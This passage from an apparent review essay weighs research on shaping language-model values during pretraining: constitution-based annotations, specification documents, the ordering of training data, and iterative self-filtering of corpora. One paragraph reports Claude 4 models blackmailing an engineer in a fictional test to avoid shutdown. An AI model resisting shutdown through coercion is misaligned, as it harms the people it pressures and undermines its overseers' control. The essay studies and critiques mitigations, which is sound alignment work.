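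The models with comments from the start most often chose the option that complied with the constitution. They also did better on moral dilemmas that nobody had written comments about, such as whether an AI should report faked results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The model with comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with comments only in midtraining, and 18 points less often than the one with no comments. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the models without early comments favoured learning and creativity.

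Comments added in midtraining were enough to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Refusing harmful requests may be a habit that developers can add late in training, while priorities between values take longer to form.

The gap on the dilemmas was only about 4 points in a smaller pair of models (1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens). The researchers take this as a sign that early comments matter more as training grows. That is encouraging, but they compared only two sizes. They measured values by the probability a model gave to each listed option, because models this small often hedge when they answer freely.

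Post-training had to match the comments for the values to carry over. When the researchers used ordinary answers to the same questions instead, most of the benefit on the dilemmas disappeared. They call this match *persona binding* because it attaches the assistant to the character that wrote the comments. The assistant could still pick up principles that post-training left out. After the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article, the model with early comments still cited it about 21% as often as before, while the model with no comments never cited it.

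The models' values also held up better than their refusals. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened the values of all the models, but those with early comments stayed ahead of the others. The same training raised the success rate of one set of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early comments gave no clear advantage. Mixing a few thousand safety examples into the chemistry lessons prevented most of the damage.

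Trials with the smaller model give some idea of why the comments work. Third-person comments and neutral summaries did little to improve compliance with the constitution. Comments on harmful documents also did little if the model didn't learn to predict those documents. This is one small experiment, but it suggests that a model learns more from a judgement when it has also learned the document being judged.

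This method changes the sample the least of these, because the original text stays in place and keeps almost its original share of the corpus. Notes are added to one document in ten. The corpus therefore still contains a wide range of human opinion, but the added notes all comment on it from the same point of view because they follow a single constitution.

### Documents about the rules

A developer can also add documents that describe the intended character, without changing the rest of the corpus. Suppose every example in post-training shows an assistant recommending the cheapest train ticket. These examples are consistent with both an assistant that cares about the user's budget and one that always picks the lowest number. A document explaining why the assistant recommends the cheapest ticket could determine which of the two the model learns to be.

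Chloe Li and co-authors tested this idea in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). A model specification is a developer's written account of how a model should behave. Baines and colleagues summarise the work as showing that training on documents about a specification can shape how a model generalises from later examples. They found the same effect with their trading clerks, then showed that a few conflicting examples can override it.

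Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used a similar method at Anthropic to try to fix a failure in the Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Most of those models' safety training was ordinary chat. The researchers think the models treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AIs in such stories. In a related test, a model misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

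The researchers had language models write documents about Claude's constitution and fiction in which an AI follows it and the narrator explains the AI's reasons. They trained a base model on this material and then on a small set of conversations. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

About 12,000 of the stories showed an AI with good "mental health", for example setting boundaries or handling criticism calmly. Adding them to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the mental health theme mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked as well.

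They also found that explanations reduced misbehaviour more than examples of good conduct alone. In a fine-tuning experiment, 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining to do something unethical reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the AI instead advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well. Baines and colleagues found that descriptions of a rule were less effective without examples of an AI following it, so a developer probably needs both.

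The benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning in the Anthropic experiments, but in the trading experiments most of it disappeared for models that answered without reasoning first. A model that did reason first often considered the charter, and sometimes quoted it word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew. The results probably differed because Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, while the trading task rewarded choices that fitted both the charter and the lowest price.

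Documents like these add the company's views to the corpus and leave the human-written text unchanged. A model can learn what those views are without adopting them. Kutasov and colleagues noticed that their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### The order of the text

The order of texts in a corpus doesn't usually matter to corpus linguists, but it matters in pretraining because training on the same texts in a different order can produce a different model.

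Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, showed this with very small models and an invented language. The sentences described people, and rules connected the details. For example, anyone called Bob had to be a builder. Sentences that broke a rule were called misaligned. In one version of the training data, the share of misaligned sentences stayed at 40% throughout. In the other, it rose steadily from 5% to 80%, for nearly the same total. The researchers then fine-tuned both sets of models on correct sentences only.

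When the models wrote freely afterwards, both kinds almost always followed the rules. But they differed in how much probability they gave to each job when the researchers started a sentence about Bob. Models that had initially seen mostly correct sentences gave less probability to wrong answers, a difference that an ordinary test of the finished models would have missed.

A second experiment suggests an explanation: a behaviour is easier to suppress if it doesn't share components with another. The models had to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples they saw. Some trained on an even mixture of the two tasks throughout, while others started with 90% of one task and ended with an even mixture. Bruijns and colleagues then taught the models to refuse one of the tasks. The models trained evenly throughout often began refusing the other task too, and the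 rest seldom did. In the evenly trained models, both tasks relied on the same component, while in the others they relied on partly separate ones.

If this holds for large models, a constant natural mixture might be a poor way to teach the difference between good and bad conduct, even when the overall proportions are right. But a rule about Bob's job is very different from a moral norm. Late exposure to bad examples is also risky, since Tice and colleagues' models behaved worst when stories about misaligned AIs came near the end of training.

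Sam and colleagues tested timing with real text by introducing the rewritten pages, refusals and warning tags from *Safety Pretraining* at different points in training. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started on this material 20% or 60% of the way through training were the safest. With the search procedure that avoids the warning tag, starting at the beginning was best, presumably because the model had more time to learn what the tag means.

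Models that started on the material earlier also saw more of it, so timing and amount varied together. Sam and colleagues conclude that timing must matter too, since more material didn't consistently make a model safer. That doesn't follow, because a medium amount might be best regardless of when training introduces it. A clean test would vary the timing and keep the amount constant, as Bruijns and colleagues very nearly did.

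*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes closer, since the models given comments early and those given them late learned from the same text, and the models given them early had better values. Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that inserting stories about AI late worked as well as inserting them early. Their stories closely resembled their test questions, while the models trained on comments had to apply what they learned to a new kind of dilemma. Early exposure may matter most when models have to apply a value to situations unlike those in the training text.

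### Letting each model choose the next one's text

All these methods use one model to prepare text for another. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes repeating this in a cycle. A developer trains a model on a corpus, has the model score every document against a written constitution, and removes the documents that score badly. The developer then trains a new model on the remaining documents and repeats the process. Young hasn't tested the idea, but parts of it are already in use. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to help filter the training data for Llama 3.

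Young proves that the process must stop, because each round can only remove documents and the corpus is finite. At that point, the model rejects none of the documents it was trained on. This is a weak guarantee, since the process could stop at a very narrow corpus, or even an empty one. Young acknowledges that the final corpus will reflect any flaws in the constitution.

The more useful claim is about speed. If each round removes a share p of the remaining harmful text, the share left after n rounds is

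(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 80%, two rounds would leave 4%. Young says this works even if the models never get better at filtering. But a filter that classified every document as its predecessor did would remove nothing in the second round, since every remaining document has already passed. Later rounds remove more only if each model classifies some documents differently from the last, and the new classifications may not be better.

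The main danger is that one model's filtering mistakes affect the next model's training data. Suppose each round of filtering wrongly removes 10% of the remaining harmless text in some dialect and 2% of everyone else's. After five rounds, 59% of the dialect's harmless text remains, compared with 90% of the rest. The error rate for the dialect could also rise, because each new model is trained on less of it and may treat it as more unusual.

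Young considers a related worry, that a model trained on clean text might not recognise harmful text, and replies that obvious abuse would stand out as unlike anything the model had read. That might work for gore or slurs, but unfamiliar writing isn't necessarily harmful, and a filter that treats it as harmful will remove whatever is rare. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the models trained on the most heavily filtered text were the worst at identifying toxicity, which is further evidence against Young's reply.

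Young suggests a gentler version that reweights documents instead of deleting them. The model compares documents in pairs, and each document's weight in the next round is multiplied by the share of comparisons it won. The effect still compounds quickly. If one document wins 60% of its comparisons in every round and another wins 40%, the first document's weight relative to the second grows by a factor of 1.5 each round, or about 7.6 over five rounds.

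Methods that add text can create the same kind of loop. A model trained on pages rewritten by Llama or stories written by Claude may later write such material for its successor, and chatbots' habits also reach new models through the open web. With each generation, slightly more of the training text could explain and disapprove in the same way, even if no human documents are deleted.

Young argues that people can at least inspect the result, because documents are much easier to read than a model's internal numbers. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen documents and found nothing harmful, they could be about 95% confident that less than 0.1% of the corpus was harmful. In a corpus of 500 million documents, that still allows for almost 500,000 harmful ones. Reviewers who read only the surviving documents also couldn't tell whether the corpus was losing a dialect or a point of view. To check,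 they would have to sample the rejected documents too, especially those that one model had accepted and the next had rejected.
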